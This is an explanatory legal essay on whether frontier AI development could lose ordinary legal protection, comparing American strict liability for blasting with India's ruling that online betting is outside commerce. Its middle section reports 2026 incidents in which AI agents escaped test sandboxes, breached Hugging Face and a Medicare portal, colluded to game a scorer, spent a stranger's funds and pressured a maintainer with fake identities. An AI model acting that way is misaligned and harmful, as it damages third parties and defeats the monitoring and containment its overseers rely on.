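# Could advanced AI development be classed as an inherently dangerous trade without ordinary legal protection?

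## What protection does a trade ordinarily have, and how can the law withdraw it?

Legal systems treat a few trades worse than ordinary businesses. In most American states, a firm that blasts with dynamite must pay for the damage it does to its neighbours, even if it took every precaution. In India, a betting company has no constitutional right to stay in business, however honestly it operates. Some lawyers want to add frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them, to these trades. The American law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat it as they treat blasting or keeping a pet tiger. The blaster and the betting company face quite different legal disadvantages, though, and the two are easy to confuse.

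### The ordinary position

An ordinary business, such as a bakery or a software company, may operate unless a law forbids it, and its owners don't have to prove in advance that it is useful or safe. In many countries the constitution also protects trade. Article 19(1)(g) of the Indian constitution, for example, protects the freedom to carry on a trade, and a company that thinks a statute infringes this freedom can ask a court to strike down the statute. The power of courts to set aside legislation that conflicts with the constitution is called constitutional review. British courts have no such power over Acts of Parliament, so Parliament can restrict or ban a trade by statute.

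Early rulings in an Indian dispute over online gaming show how courts can protect a trade. In 2021 Tamil Nadu and Karnataka made it a crime to run online betting, even on games of skill such as rummy, and the gaming companies sued. As the Supreme Court of India recounts in *State of Tamil Nadu v. Junglee Games India Pvt. Ltd* (2026), the Madras High Court struck down the Tamil Nadu provisions that August, partly because a blanket ban failed the test of proportionality, which asks whether a restriction goes further than its purpose can justify. Six months later the Karnataka High Court struck down that state's law too and ordered officials not to interfere with the companies' business.

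Ordinary protection also covers accidents. Tort law lets people who have suffered harm sue whoever caused it for compensation. In the United States, Britain and India, much of it is common law, which judges have built up by deciding cases. By default, a person is liable for an accident only if they were negligent, meaning that they failed to take reasonable care. The Wisconsin Supreme Court explained in *Kelli Brandenburg v. Robert Luethi* (2014) that a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that there was an actual loss.

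This rule already applies to AI developers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the duty is owed to everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk, with no need for a contract or a new statute. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company's researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm to test its abilities. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages machines around the world. The company may be liable if its precautions fell short, though the paper adds that courts had so far decided little, if anything, about general-purpose models.

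If the precautions were reasonable, the owners of the machines bear the loss themselves. Negligence law therefore protects the trade as well as its victims, and it protects the trade more than one might expect because courts ask a narrow question. Weil gives the example of a driver who hits someone with an SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed so large a car or whether the trip was worth the danger to everyone else on the road. On Weil's reading, a court would likewise examine how a developer tested a model but would probably not question the decision to build it.

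### Four departures

The law can depart from this position in four ways, which can be ranked roughly by severity. It can combine them, or impose a severe one without first trying a milder one. A blasting firm can need a permit and also be liable without fault for damage it causes, and a legislature can ban a trade that courts have never treated as specially dangerous.

| Legal position | Who bears the cost of an accident that reasonable care did not prevent? | May the trade go on? |
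|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trade | The victim | Yes, and where courts review statutes the owner can challenge a ban |
| Strict liability | The business | Yes, with the same right to challenge a ban |
| Licensing as a privilege | The victim, unless a statute says otherwise | Only with the state's permission |
| Loss of constitutional protection | The victim, unless a statute says otherwise | Yes, until a legislature bans it; the owner then has no right to trade to rely on |
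| Outright prohibition | Often the operator, because breaking a safety statute is strong evidence of negligence | No |

### Dynamite, and who pays

Strict liability makes a business pay for the harm it causes whether or not it took reasonable care. American courts apply it to a short list of activities that they class as abnormally dangerous. Most of them draw their tests from the Restatement, the American Law Institute's summary of judge-made law, which is influential but binds only where courts adopt it. Roughly, the activity must be dangerous even in careful hands, and it must be uncommon. (Steven Shavell (2024) finds the requirement of danger sensible and the requirement of rarity a mistake, since it lets off common and dangerous activities such as hunting.)

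On 27 November 1962 contractors digging a tunnel for New York City set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a garage in Brooklyn. Ann Spano, who owned the garage, said the blast had wrecked it, and a man named Davis said it had damaged his car, which was there for repairs. Neither tried to prove that the contractors had been careless. The trial court held the contractors liable anyway, but two appeal courts ruled for the contractors because New York law had, since 1893, required proof of negligence unless the blast physically invaded the neighbour's property, for example by throwing rocks onto it.

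In *Spano v. Perini Corp* (1969), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, abandoned the 1893 rule, as most other American states had already done. The 1893 judges had worried that liability without fault would effectively stop landowners from blasting and so hold back the growth of towns. Chief Judge Fuld replied that the neighbour in the old case had never asked anyone to stop. The question was "not whether it was lawful or proper to engage in blasting" but whether the blaster or the innocent neighbour should bear the cost of the damage. Blasting carries a substantial risk however careful the blaster is, and Fuld saw no reason to let even a careful firm impose that risk on its neighbours without paying for the damage. He called the new rule "absolute liability". It is now usually called strict liability, and Indian lawyers use "absolute liability" for a harsher rule.

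Nothing else about the trade changed. The contractors had committed no offence, needed no new permission and were working for the city. Spano still had to prove that the blast had caused the damage, which the contractors' expert blamed on poor maintenance, and the court sent the case back for lower-court judges to weigh that evidence. In Weil's account, strict liability also covers only the foreseeable harms that flow from whatever makes the activity dangerous, so a tiger's owner is liable for a bite but presumably not for a visitor who trips over the water bowl.

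Liability can have the same effect as a ban, because a firm that expects to pay out more in damages than it earns will close. Weil accepts this for AI and regards it as the purpose of the rule, since the prospect of liability would slow a developer only when the expected harm began to rival the benefits, which is when caution is worthwhile.

### Gambling, and whether the state may forbid it

Under a licensing regime, a company needs a regulator's permission before it acts, whereas an ordinary business acts first and answers for the results. Many licences are compatible with a right to trade, because the state must grant one to any applicant who meets the conditions. A licence is a privilege when the applicant had no right to the trade to begin with, so the state can limit the number of licences or issue none.

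The Indian gaming dispute reached the Supreme Court on the question of whether such a right exists. In May 2026 two judges reversed both High Courts and upheld the state bans. They held that betting is *res extra commercium*, "a thing outside commerce", which in Indian constitutional law means a trade that nobody has a fundamental right to carry on, and that betting on a game of skill is still betting. *No Constitutional Protection For Betting On Games Of Skill* (Shrivastava, 2026) quotes the central step, which is that once the companies' business counts as betting and gambling, "the question of applicability of Article 19 does not arise". Because the companies had no fundamental right to carry on this trade, even a total ban did not have to pass the test of proportionality. The court has since dismissed the companies' petitions for review, so the ruling stands (Tupikova, 2026, *Supreme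 Court of India Dismisses Junglee Games Review Petitions*).

The High Courts and the Supreme Court considered the same statutes and businesses, and much of the difference in outcome came from how the judges classified the trade. In the Supreme Court Observer's *From Skill to Stakes*, Sudhanshu Kumar and Harsha N find the reasoning somewhat circular, because the label "betting" settles the constitutional question before anyone asks whether a ban is reasonable. The criticism seems fair, and it matters for any other trade that might be labelled this way. The companies did not lose every protection, though, as the judges still examined whether the states had the power to legislate on betting and whether the laws were manifestly arbitrary.

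Losing constitutional protection does not make a trade illegal. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, each state may make its own choice about betting. Karnataka's amended definition of gaming excludes lotteries and bets on horse races. Sikkim and Nagaland set up licensing schemes for online games, while Telangana forbids all gaming for money. The case did not decide who should pay when a gambler is ruined, because the dispute was between companies and governments.

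An outright ban requires a further act by a legislature. In August 2025 India's national parliament passed the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, which Bar and Bench, in *Supreme Court seeks Centre's response to plea challenging online gaming law*, describes as the first central law to ban online games for stakes nationwide. The Supreme Court had not yet ruled on it in mid-2026, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025*. Kumar and Harsha expect the right to trade to give the operators little help, and think the serious argument left is the federalism question of whether betting is a matter for the states alone. A legislature can also ban a trade that keeps its protection, but it must then be ready to justify the ban in court.

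### "Inherently dangerous"

The legal term "inherently dangerous" can be narrower than its ordinary meaning, which would cover dynamite. Before the Spano decision, New York courts did not count blasting as "inherently dangerous" work, as the court in *Carmel Associates, Inc. v. Turner* noted.

American courts mostly use the phrase "inherently dangerous" to decide when someone must answer for an independent contractor's carelessness. The person who hired the contractor is not normally liable, but inherently dangerous work is an exception. In the Wisconsin case, Robert Luethi had hired a firm to spray his pasture with a herbicide that could kill 56 woody species, and his neighbours claimed damage to 79 trees. The court asked whether the work carried a naturally expected risk of harm and whether precautions could reduce that risk to a reasonable level. It answered yes to both, so the exception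 applied. On precautions, the test for strict liability is nearly the opposite, because it requires that the danger remain even with reasonable care. The court refused to make Luethi strictly liable because doing so would have erased the distinction between "inherently dangerous" and "extrahazardous" activity. His neighbours still had to show that he had failed to use ordinary care.

New York judges have defined "inherently dangerous" differently. In the Appellate Division's *Deitrich v. Binghamton Road Electric, LLC* (2026), a prefabricated shed 14 feet wide struck a road worker as a haulier towed it through a construction site. The worker argued that moving oversized loads was inherently dangerous, so the dealer that sold the shed should be liable for the haulier's conduct. The majority disagreed, reasoning that a careful driver creates no significant risk. The special state permit the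 load required did not change its conclusion. The majority therefore looked for a danger that remains even when the work is done carefully, whereas Wisconsin's test is whether care can reduce the danger. The majority quoted an earlier admission that courts had defined the phrase "not always with perfect consistency". Justice Fisher, dissenting, observed that under the state's precedents washing a rubber mat on a sidewalk may be inherently dangerous while trucking gravel over hilly, unpaved roads may not be.

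Colorado gives "inherently dangerous" another meaning. According to *Colorado Lawyer* (2018), anyone there who carries on an inherently dangerous activity must exercise the highest possible degree of skill and care, and failing to do so is negligence. Strict liability differs in what the victim must prove. The Transportation Research Board, summarising one contractor case, explains that a victim of "inherently dangerous" work must still prove negligence, whereas a victim of "ultrahazardous" work, such as storing explosives, need not.

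Asking whether frontier AI development is an inherently dangerous trade therefore raises several separate questions, as the escaped worm shows. In Wisconsin's sense of the phrase, the developer might be liable for the conduct of an outside firm it had hired to run the test. In Colorado's sense, the developer would owe the highest possible care in containing the worm. If a court classed such tests as abnormally dangerous, the owners of the damaged machines would have to show that the worm caused their losses, but not that the containment was careless. None of these rulings would stop the next test; a legislature would have to require a licence or pass a ban. The developer's constitutional right to trade, if it had one, would matter only if it challenged that law in court.

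## Which parts of frontier AI development create the danger?

Courts attach strict liability to particular activities. New York's courts, for example, applied it to blasting, not to the construction trade as a whole. Frontier AI development also consists of several activities, which endanger different people in different ways.

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Agents caused the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's testing body. In several of the activities below, an agent can injure a stranger without anyone intending harm. In others, harm normally requires a thief or a malicious user, who would share the blame.

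| Activity | What could go wrong | Who would be hurt | Does the harm need a wrongdoer outside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns to cheat, or reaches outside systems while it practises | Owners of those systems, and later anyone the model affects | No |
| Enhancing capabilities after training | The model outgrows the safeguards around it | Anyone the model affects | No |
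| Testing dangerous capabilities | The model attacks real targets instead of practice ones | Strangers | No |
| Storing model weights | Someone copies the weights and runs the model without safeguards | Whoever the thief attacks | Yes, unless a model copies itself out |
| Internal deployment | An agent exceeds its instructions while it has access to real systems | The developer first, then outsiders | No |
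| Access through the company's servers | A customer misuses the model, or an agent exceeds an honest customer's instructions | Targets of the misuse, or the customer | Sometimes |
| Open-weight release | Users remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model | Anyone | Usually |

### Building and testing a model

Training can create danger even before a model leaves the company. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, often as an agent with tools, and an automated grader rewards success. OpenAI's technical report on the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, describes one such exercise. On 8 May 2026, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried to break through to the internet and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded, and an internal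 team noticed some of this at around the time.

Training can also do harm that appears much later. In another exercise, OpenAI told an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received the reward, which made it more likely to cheat the same way again. OpenAI also reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the July breach and found that attempts to probe off-limits systems became more frequent as the run went on. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that graders had rewarded cheating and hacking in earlier runs. If Bengio is right, the victim of an attack that happened during a test might have to trace it back to a mistake in training.

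A developer can keep improving a model after the main training run by training it further on particular skills, giving it better tools or letting it work longer on each task. The model that led the July breach was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, but OpenAI had trained the breach model to be unusually persistent and to work well with other agents. Agents also became more likely to join in the misbehaviour when OpenAI let them reason for longer. A legal definition based only on a model's size would miss the effects of both the training and the longer reasoning.

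Most of the known harm has occurred during testing. Developers switch off the safeguards that customers encounter so they can learn the worst a model could do. In hacking tests, they also give the model something to attack. That leaves containment as the main precaution.

### Keeping, using and sharing it

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it on their own computers without the developer's filters and monitoring. The 2026 incidents provide little evidence about theft, but they suggest that a developer can lose track of its own copies. After the July breach, OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down the whole family of models involved by 23 July. They then found one more, little-used version and shut it down on 29 July. The company has since moved copies from their original research locations to restricted storage.

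In internal deployment, a developer uses its own model inside the company. Staff want agents to work on real systems, so the company cannot simply lock them in a test environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists containment as the protection during research, but close monitoring and tests of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend) for internal use. Agents can also work for a long time without help. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that agents can rebuild complex programs that would take a person weeks. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents clearly acting against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and deceived.

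Most customers use frontier models through the developer's servers, where the developer can filter requests, monitor agents and cut customers off. Harm at this stage often requires someone to misuse the model. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in November 2025 that state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude to try to break into American government systems (Porcaro, 2026, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous*). An agent can also harm an honest customer by disobeying them. OpenAI monitors whether agents follow customers' instructions, but its *Misalignment monitoring* guide warns that the monitor can miss problems and tells customers to keep a human in charge of approving consequential actions.

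A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up these controls. Tests that OpenAI ran after the July breach hint that its agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack off-limits systems when they ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. Those protections are not part of the model's weights, so a person who downloads the weights would have to rebuild them, and a malicious person would not do so.

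### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol and the persistent research model, which the company never intended to release. The agents ran in an isolated environment with no direct internet access, and a monitoring tool checked for suspicious activity. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber filters and ran the agents without the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that customers get.

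On 8 July agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in supporting software. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's live systems and ran their own commands on 41 server processes. They downloaded four private code repositories and took some credentials and internal data. They also took a private file from a user's account, and used an account at an unnamed company and a program belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal. Hugging Face replaced its compromised credentials, hired forensic specialists and went to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

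Hugging Face, the victim, found the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's staff received an alert that looked unrelated. They linked it to the intrusion on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, and the company told the public the next day.

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records. Their report of 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Roughly 700 joined the attack. Many had been stuck on unsolvable tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. They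 attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. The agents' written reasoning shows that they went ahead despite recognising that the attack was out of bounds and unethical.

The three investigators took no payment, but they had only six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company could redact non-public information. They did not check OpenAI's account, so the company that would be the defendant supplied much of the evidence on its precautions and response.

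### The Medicare portal

A few weeks before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and nobody at OpenAI knew until much later. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards usual in public models. On 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

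The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords, or deleted anything. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said no personal information was believed to have been accessed. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

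OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of past training and testing runs. The company waited until 10 September to tell the Australian government, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff there did not see the email until the following afternoon, and the agency's cybersecurity team did not confirm the flaw until 15 September.

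The Medicare breach was one of many. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Forlini reports that the company did not discover or disclose most of them until months later. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from an unnamed government website that had initially blocked it. In another, an agent spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to finish a task, describing the funds in its reasoning as "effectively abandoned".

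OpenAI does not always report such events promptly. Nolan (2026) writes in *Fortune* that agents also took over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. There may therefore be more cases than are publicly known.

### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has also had trouble. In late July 2026 it ran a single hacking challenge 122 times with agents using seven models. On 28 July it detected that some agents had targeted real people and organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*.

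In the most serious case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Agents also created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The AI Security Institute had allowed internet access and disabled the filters against cyber misuse, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*. The institute detected the problem within days and published its account by early August, far faster than OpenAI did in the Medicare case.

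The other two actions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model was on sale in the configuration the institute tested, as Dunton notes, so the results don't show how often a customer's agent would behave this way.

Anthropic had four further incidents of its own. An outside firm had built hacking tests in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic says the models ran without the cyber safeguards that protect its released products. It then searched its records, using Claude to review 9.2 million of them, and found no other cases as serious.

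### Would more care have prevented these accidents?

Some of this looks like ordinary carelessness. On 27 June a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of suspicious activity in its research network. Staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal software service until it failed, and investigators discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The next day the agents escaped again through a different flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed, and failed to act on, several signs. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

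OpenAI now blocks models from the live internet during training and evaluation, a simple precaution it could presumably have taken earlier. Anthropic's four incidents began with a configuration error, which is close to textbook negligence.

OpenAI says its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it rechecked, which suggests that ordinary customers face a much smaller risk than strangers did in July. But a developer has to switch off these customer safeguards to measure what a model can do without them, which is what a thief or a determined criminal would want to know. The relevant precaution for capability testing is therefore containment, which failed in July because of a flaw that nobody had known about. *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026) suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent if the flaw was not reasonably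 evident to it. That defence looks weaker for July than for the earlier escapes, because by then OpenAI had just watched its agents find and use an unknown flaw in the same software.

When a company runs so many agents, even a very low failure rate per agent can leave a real chance of an accident, so a large reduction in risk may not be enough. If the hundredfold improvement had applied to the July test, 7 agents rather than 700 would have been inclined to attack. In the actual test, a single agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest. The estimate of 7 agents is only illustrative, because the agents influenced one another and OpenAI's figure comes from preliminary experiments.

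On balance, these cases are better evidence that developers were careless than that care cannot remove the danger. Competent companies with a strong interest in containing their models failed repeatedly, but nobody has tested what would have happened if the test environment had been fully cut off from other networks, or if staff had stopped the test on 27 June.

These accidents also provide little evidence of how bad an accident could be. The agents injured nobody and, as far as is known, destroyed nothing of value. Porcaro, who wants courts to treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous, describes the data lost in July as "fairly benign", though more sensitive targets are easy to imagine. The accidents also do not show whether criminals will use a model to cause mass harm, because each began with a company or government body running its own test or research task.

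### What the developers say about the remaining risk

OpenAI has been fairly open that its safeguards are incomplete. Its technical report advises organisations never to assume that any single control is fully robust, and says the scale of training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved in the intended way. Impossible tasks were a large part of the trouble in July. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

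In August, OpenAI wrote of "growing risks" from more capable systems in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under its own safety policy. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, ideally in a safety case, the structured argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI conceded that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The same day, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security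 concerns*). The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

These statements could support different claims in court. A company's admission that it could have responded sooner to a warning would help a victim prove negligence. A statement that no one yet knows how to make the work as safe as aviation would help a victim argue that the danger remains however careful the company is.

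## How does a trade lose its constitutional protection in India?

Indian courts decide whether a trade has constitutional protection based on the kind of trade it is, not how carefully it is run. They have developed the rules mostly in liquor and gambling cases, and they have not been consistent.

### The right to trade and its limits

Article 19(1)(g) gives the right "to carry on any occupation, trade or business" only to citizens. Foreigners therefore cannot rely on it, and an Indian company normally does so through its shareholders. Article 19(6) lets the state impose "reasonable restrictions" on the right in the interests of the general public, and also lets it run a trade itself and exclude everyone else.

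A court applying these clauses first asks whether a law restricts someone's trade. If it does, the state has to show that the restriction is reasonable. Courts now usually judge this with a proportionality test, which requires a law to pursue a legitimate aim, help achieve it, go no further than necessary, and fairly balance the public benefit against the burden on the trader. Even a total ban can be reasonable. In 2005 the Supreme Court upheld Gujarat's ban on slaughtering bulls and bullocks of any age, although butchers had a protected right to their trade.

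The doctrine of *res extra commercium* lets a court skip these steps, because banning something that is not a "trade" in the constitutional sense does not restrict anyone's right to trade.

### From Roman temples to Indian liquor shops

Roman jurists used the idea for things that private people could not buy or sell, such as free human beings, temples, public streets and theatres. A contract to sell one was void, though a buyer whom the seller had deceived could claim damages. The Romans kept these things off the market because they belonged to the gods, to the public or, in the case of free people, to nobody. Danger and vice had little to do with the exclusion, and wine was traded like other goods.

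Indian judges kept the phrase but applied it to activities they thought too harmful or immoral to count as commerce. The line of cases starts with *Cooverjee Bharucha* (1954), a dispute over liquor licence auctions in Ajmer. The Supreme Court borrowed a sentence from an 1890 American judgment, that a citizen has no "inherent right" to sell intoxicating liquor by retail. It added that the state could prohibit trades that are illegal, immoral or harmful to public health. But the court also discussed whether the Ajmer rules were reasonable given the nature of the liquor business, which it would hardly have needed to do if the seller had no right.

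Three years later, in *State of Bombay v. R.M.D. Chamarbaugwala* (1957), the court considered a newspaper crossword competition that Bombay wanted to license and tax. Chief Justice S.R. Das held that gambling is by its nature *extra commercium*, even when its organisers use the outward forms of business. He argued that if every profitable activity were protected until a law restricted it, people would have a fundamental right to hire out thugs for murder until the legislature stopped them. In a companion case the same day, the court treated competitions that depend substantially on skill as ordinary business with constitutional protection. The gaming industry relied on that distinction for almost seventy years.

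In *Krishna Kumar Narula* (1967), by contrast, the court held that dealing in liquor is a business and that a citizen has a right to engage in it, subject to reasonable restrictions, which could include prohibition. Chief Justice Subba Rao reasoned that people make, buy and sell liquor just as they do ghee, so if dealing in ghee is a business, dealing in liquor is too. On this view, morality helps decide how heavy a restriction may be, but not whether the right exists.

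Five judges tried to settle the matter in *Khoday Distilleries v. State of Karnataka* (1995), and came down against the liquor trade. Their main propositions were:

- The rights in Article 19 are qualified from the outset, so each has to be read together with its limits.
- The right to trade does not cover activities that are "inherently vicious and pernicious" and condemned by all civilised societies, or goods that injure public health, safety and welfare.
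- Drinking alcohol falls outside commerce because it is inherently harmful. The state can ban it entirely, and Article 47, a directive principle that tells the state to work towards prohibition, supports the ban.
- The state may instead keep the liquor trade for itself, or sell licences in whatever way raises the most money, so long as the method does not discriminate.
- Once the state permits private sellers, they may trade within the limits it sets, and it may not discriminate between qualified applicants.
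- The state cannot ban the trade in industrial alcohol or in medicines that contain alcohol, though it can regulate both, including to stop people from drinking them.

The last proposition shows that the judges were classifying uses of alcohol, so the same chemical is within commerce when a factory buys it as a solvent but outside commerce when a bar serves it as a drink.

*Khoday* did not settle whether there is a right to trade in liquor. In 2015 two judges rejected Kerala's claim that there is none, holding that the right exists wherever the state permits the trade. They then considered whether Kerala's closure of the bars in most of its hotels was reasonable, and upheld it. Their reasoning is closer to *Narula* than to *Khoday*.

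### Junglee Games

Online gambling brought the doctrine back to the Supreme Court. For more than a century, Indian gambling statutes had exempted games of "mere skill", and operators of rummy, poker and fantasy sports built their businesses on the exemption. They argued that they placed no bets themselves. According to TaxGuru, an Indian tax news site, they typically kept 7–10% of what players put in.

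In 2021 Tamil Nadu removed the exemption where games were played for money, citing addiction, cheating and reports of suicide. Anyone who bet online or organised the betting faced up to two years in prison in Tamil Nadu, while Karnataka's version carried up to one year, according to the judgment published in Supreme Court Observer's *Betting and Gambling in Games of Skill* (2026). After the Madras High Court struck down the 2021 provisions, Tamil Nadu appointed a committee under a retired judge, K. Chandru, and passed a second law that listed rummy and poker as games of chance. The High Court struck down that list in November 2023.

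Both High Courts had relied on the constitution's division of powers. Entry 34 of the State List lets states legislate on "betting and gambling", which the courts read as betting *on* gambling, meaning on games of chance. Rummy is mostly a game of skill, so on this reading the states had no power under the entry to ban it, and the companies kept their right to trade.

On 27 May 2026 Justices Pardiwala and Mahadevan rejected this reading and treated "betting and gambling" as a single expression about staking money. According to SCC Online's *Betting on games of skill is gambling, not business*, their definition has three elements: a stake, an uncertain outcome, and the hope of winning substantially more than the stake. The definition doesn't mention skill, and even an expert rummy player doesn't know whether the next hand will win.

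The judges relied on a debate in the Constituent Assembly, which drafted the constitution. On 2 September 1949 one member, H.V. Kamath, complained that Bombay was trying to ban a harmless game like rummy. T.T. Krishnamachari replied that high stakes turned the game into gambling, and that the entry existed so that states could deal with it. The judges held that the 1957 decisions concerned prize competitions and never settled whether staking money on a game of skill is betting. In *K.R. Lakshmanan* (1996) the court had protected betting on horse races, but only because the statutes of the time exempted games of skill, so the protection ends once a legislature repeals the exemption.

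The older cases leave room for this reading, and the 1949 exchange is good evidence that the drafters wanted states to be able to ban rummy for money. It is weaker evidence about the right to trade. The State List also gives states power over trade and commerce, sports and entertainments, and nobody thinks cinema owners have no right to do business because a legislature may regulate them. To conclude that the right was lost, the judges relied on *Chamarbaugwala*, which had already placed gambling outside commerce, and on their own new definition of gambling, which included any game played for stakes.

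Shrivastava reports that betting on a game of skill can still have constitutional protection if the legislature creates an exception for it. Because the legislature can also withdraw the exception, this protection does little to limit the legislature's power.

The boundary of the new category is also unclear. The judges held that a tournament with an entry fee falls outside it, because the fee buys a place in the contest and the prize does not depend on what the players paid. On this reasoning, a chess tournament with a fixed fee and a prize announced beforehand is probably safe, while an online rummy table where the players' money forms the pot is not. Kumar and Harsha, in their Supreme Court Observer article, accept that wagering on a skilled game can be called betting, but complain that the court did not clearly explain why other contests with fees, prizes and uncertain results fall outside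 the category.

### What the operators lost

Because the court did not apply proportionality, the companies could not win by showing that a milder measure than a ban, such as India's existing rules for online intermediaries, would have worked.

When a trade loses constitutional protection, courts scrutinise the state's evidence less closely, as the case over Tamil Nadu's second law shows. The law's preamble cites a survey of more than 200,000 schoolteachers, in which over 74% reported that online games had affected their students' concentration. It also records that 10,708 of 10,735 emails from the public asked for a total ban. The survey measured teachers' impressions of online games in general, not of betting, and people who write to a government about a proposed ban are not a random sample. The state had other material, including the committee's report, and may well have been right about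 the harm. The judges called the legislation well supported, but they only had to decide whether the legislature had acted arbitrarily, and they found that it clearly had not. A court applying proportionality would have had to ask how far this evidence justified banning the games outright.

The companies also lost a companion tax case, *Gameskraft*, decided the same week. The court held that the 28% goods and services tax applies to the full amount players stake, not just the platform's fee, going back to July 2017. Bar and Bench's *All in*, by the lawyer Varun Khanna, puts the total demands on the industry at more than 1.5 trillion rupees. That figure may now be too high, because Tupikova (2026), in *India Cuts GST Demands on Dream11, Gameskraft and Games24x7 by 75%*, reports that officials recalculated three of the largest demands in October and cut them by 75%. The court's view that staking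 money on an uncertain outcome is gambling, however skilled the player, led separately to the tax ruling and to the loss of the constitutional right.

Several leading companies began shutting down their money games in August 2025, within a day of Parliament passing the national ban. By the time they lost in the Supreme Court, they were mostly disputing past taxes and whether a state or national ban could be undone.

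### What the operators kept

Khanna lists the challenge for arbitrariness among the arguments the companies lost. He is right about these companies, but the judges rejected the challenge on its merits under Article 14, which guarantees equality before the law. The companies had complained that the laws lumped skilled games together with games of chance. The judges replied that the laws instead distinguished games with stakes from games without, and that this distinction had a sensible connection to addiction and financial ruin.

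Article 14 could still help in a stronger case, such as when a state licenses one betting firm and refuses an identical rival without a reason. *Khoday* explicitly keeps that protection for liquor sellers. A trader can also argue that the wrong legislature passed the law. Neither argument lets a trader challenge a ban as too harsh if it applies equally to everyone.

### Which trades fall outside commerce?

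Indian judges have looked for harm that comes from the activity itself, rather than from a careless or dishonest trader, and for moral condemnation that is old and widely shared, but they have no fixed checklist. In *Chamarbaugwala*, Das cited the Rigveda and the ancient law codes to show that Indians had long disapproved of gambling. Judges have also drawn on the text of the constitution. Article 47 names intoxicating drinks, and in *Junglee Games* the judges relied on the directive principles about health and welfare when they described the harm of online betting. According to TaxGuru, they also cited a 1995 decision, *P.N. Krishna Lal v. Government of Kerala*, for the principle that nobody has a fundamental right to trade in inherently pernicious goods.

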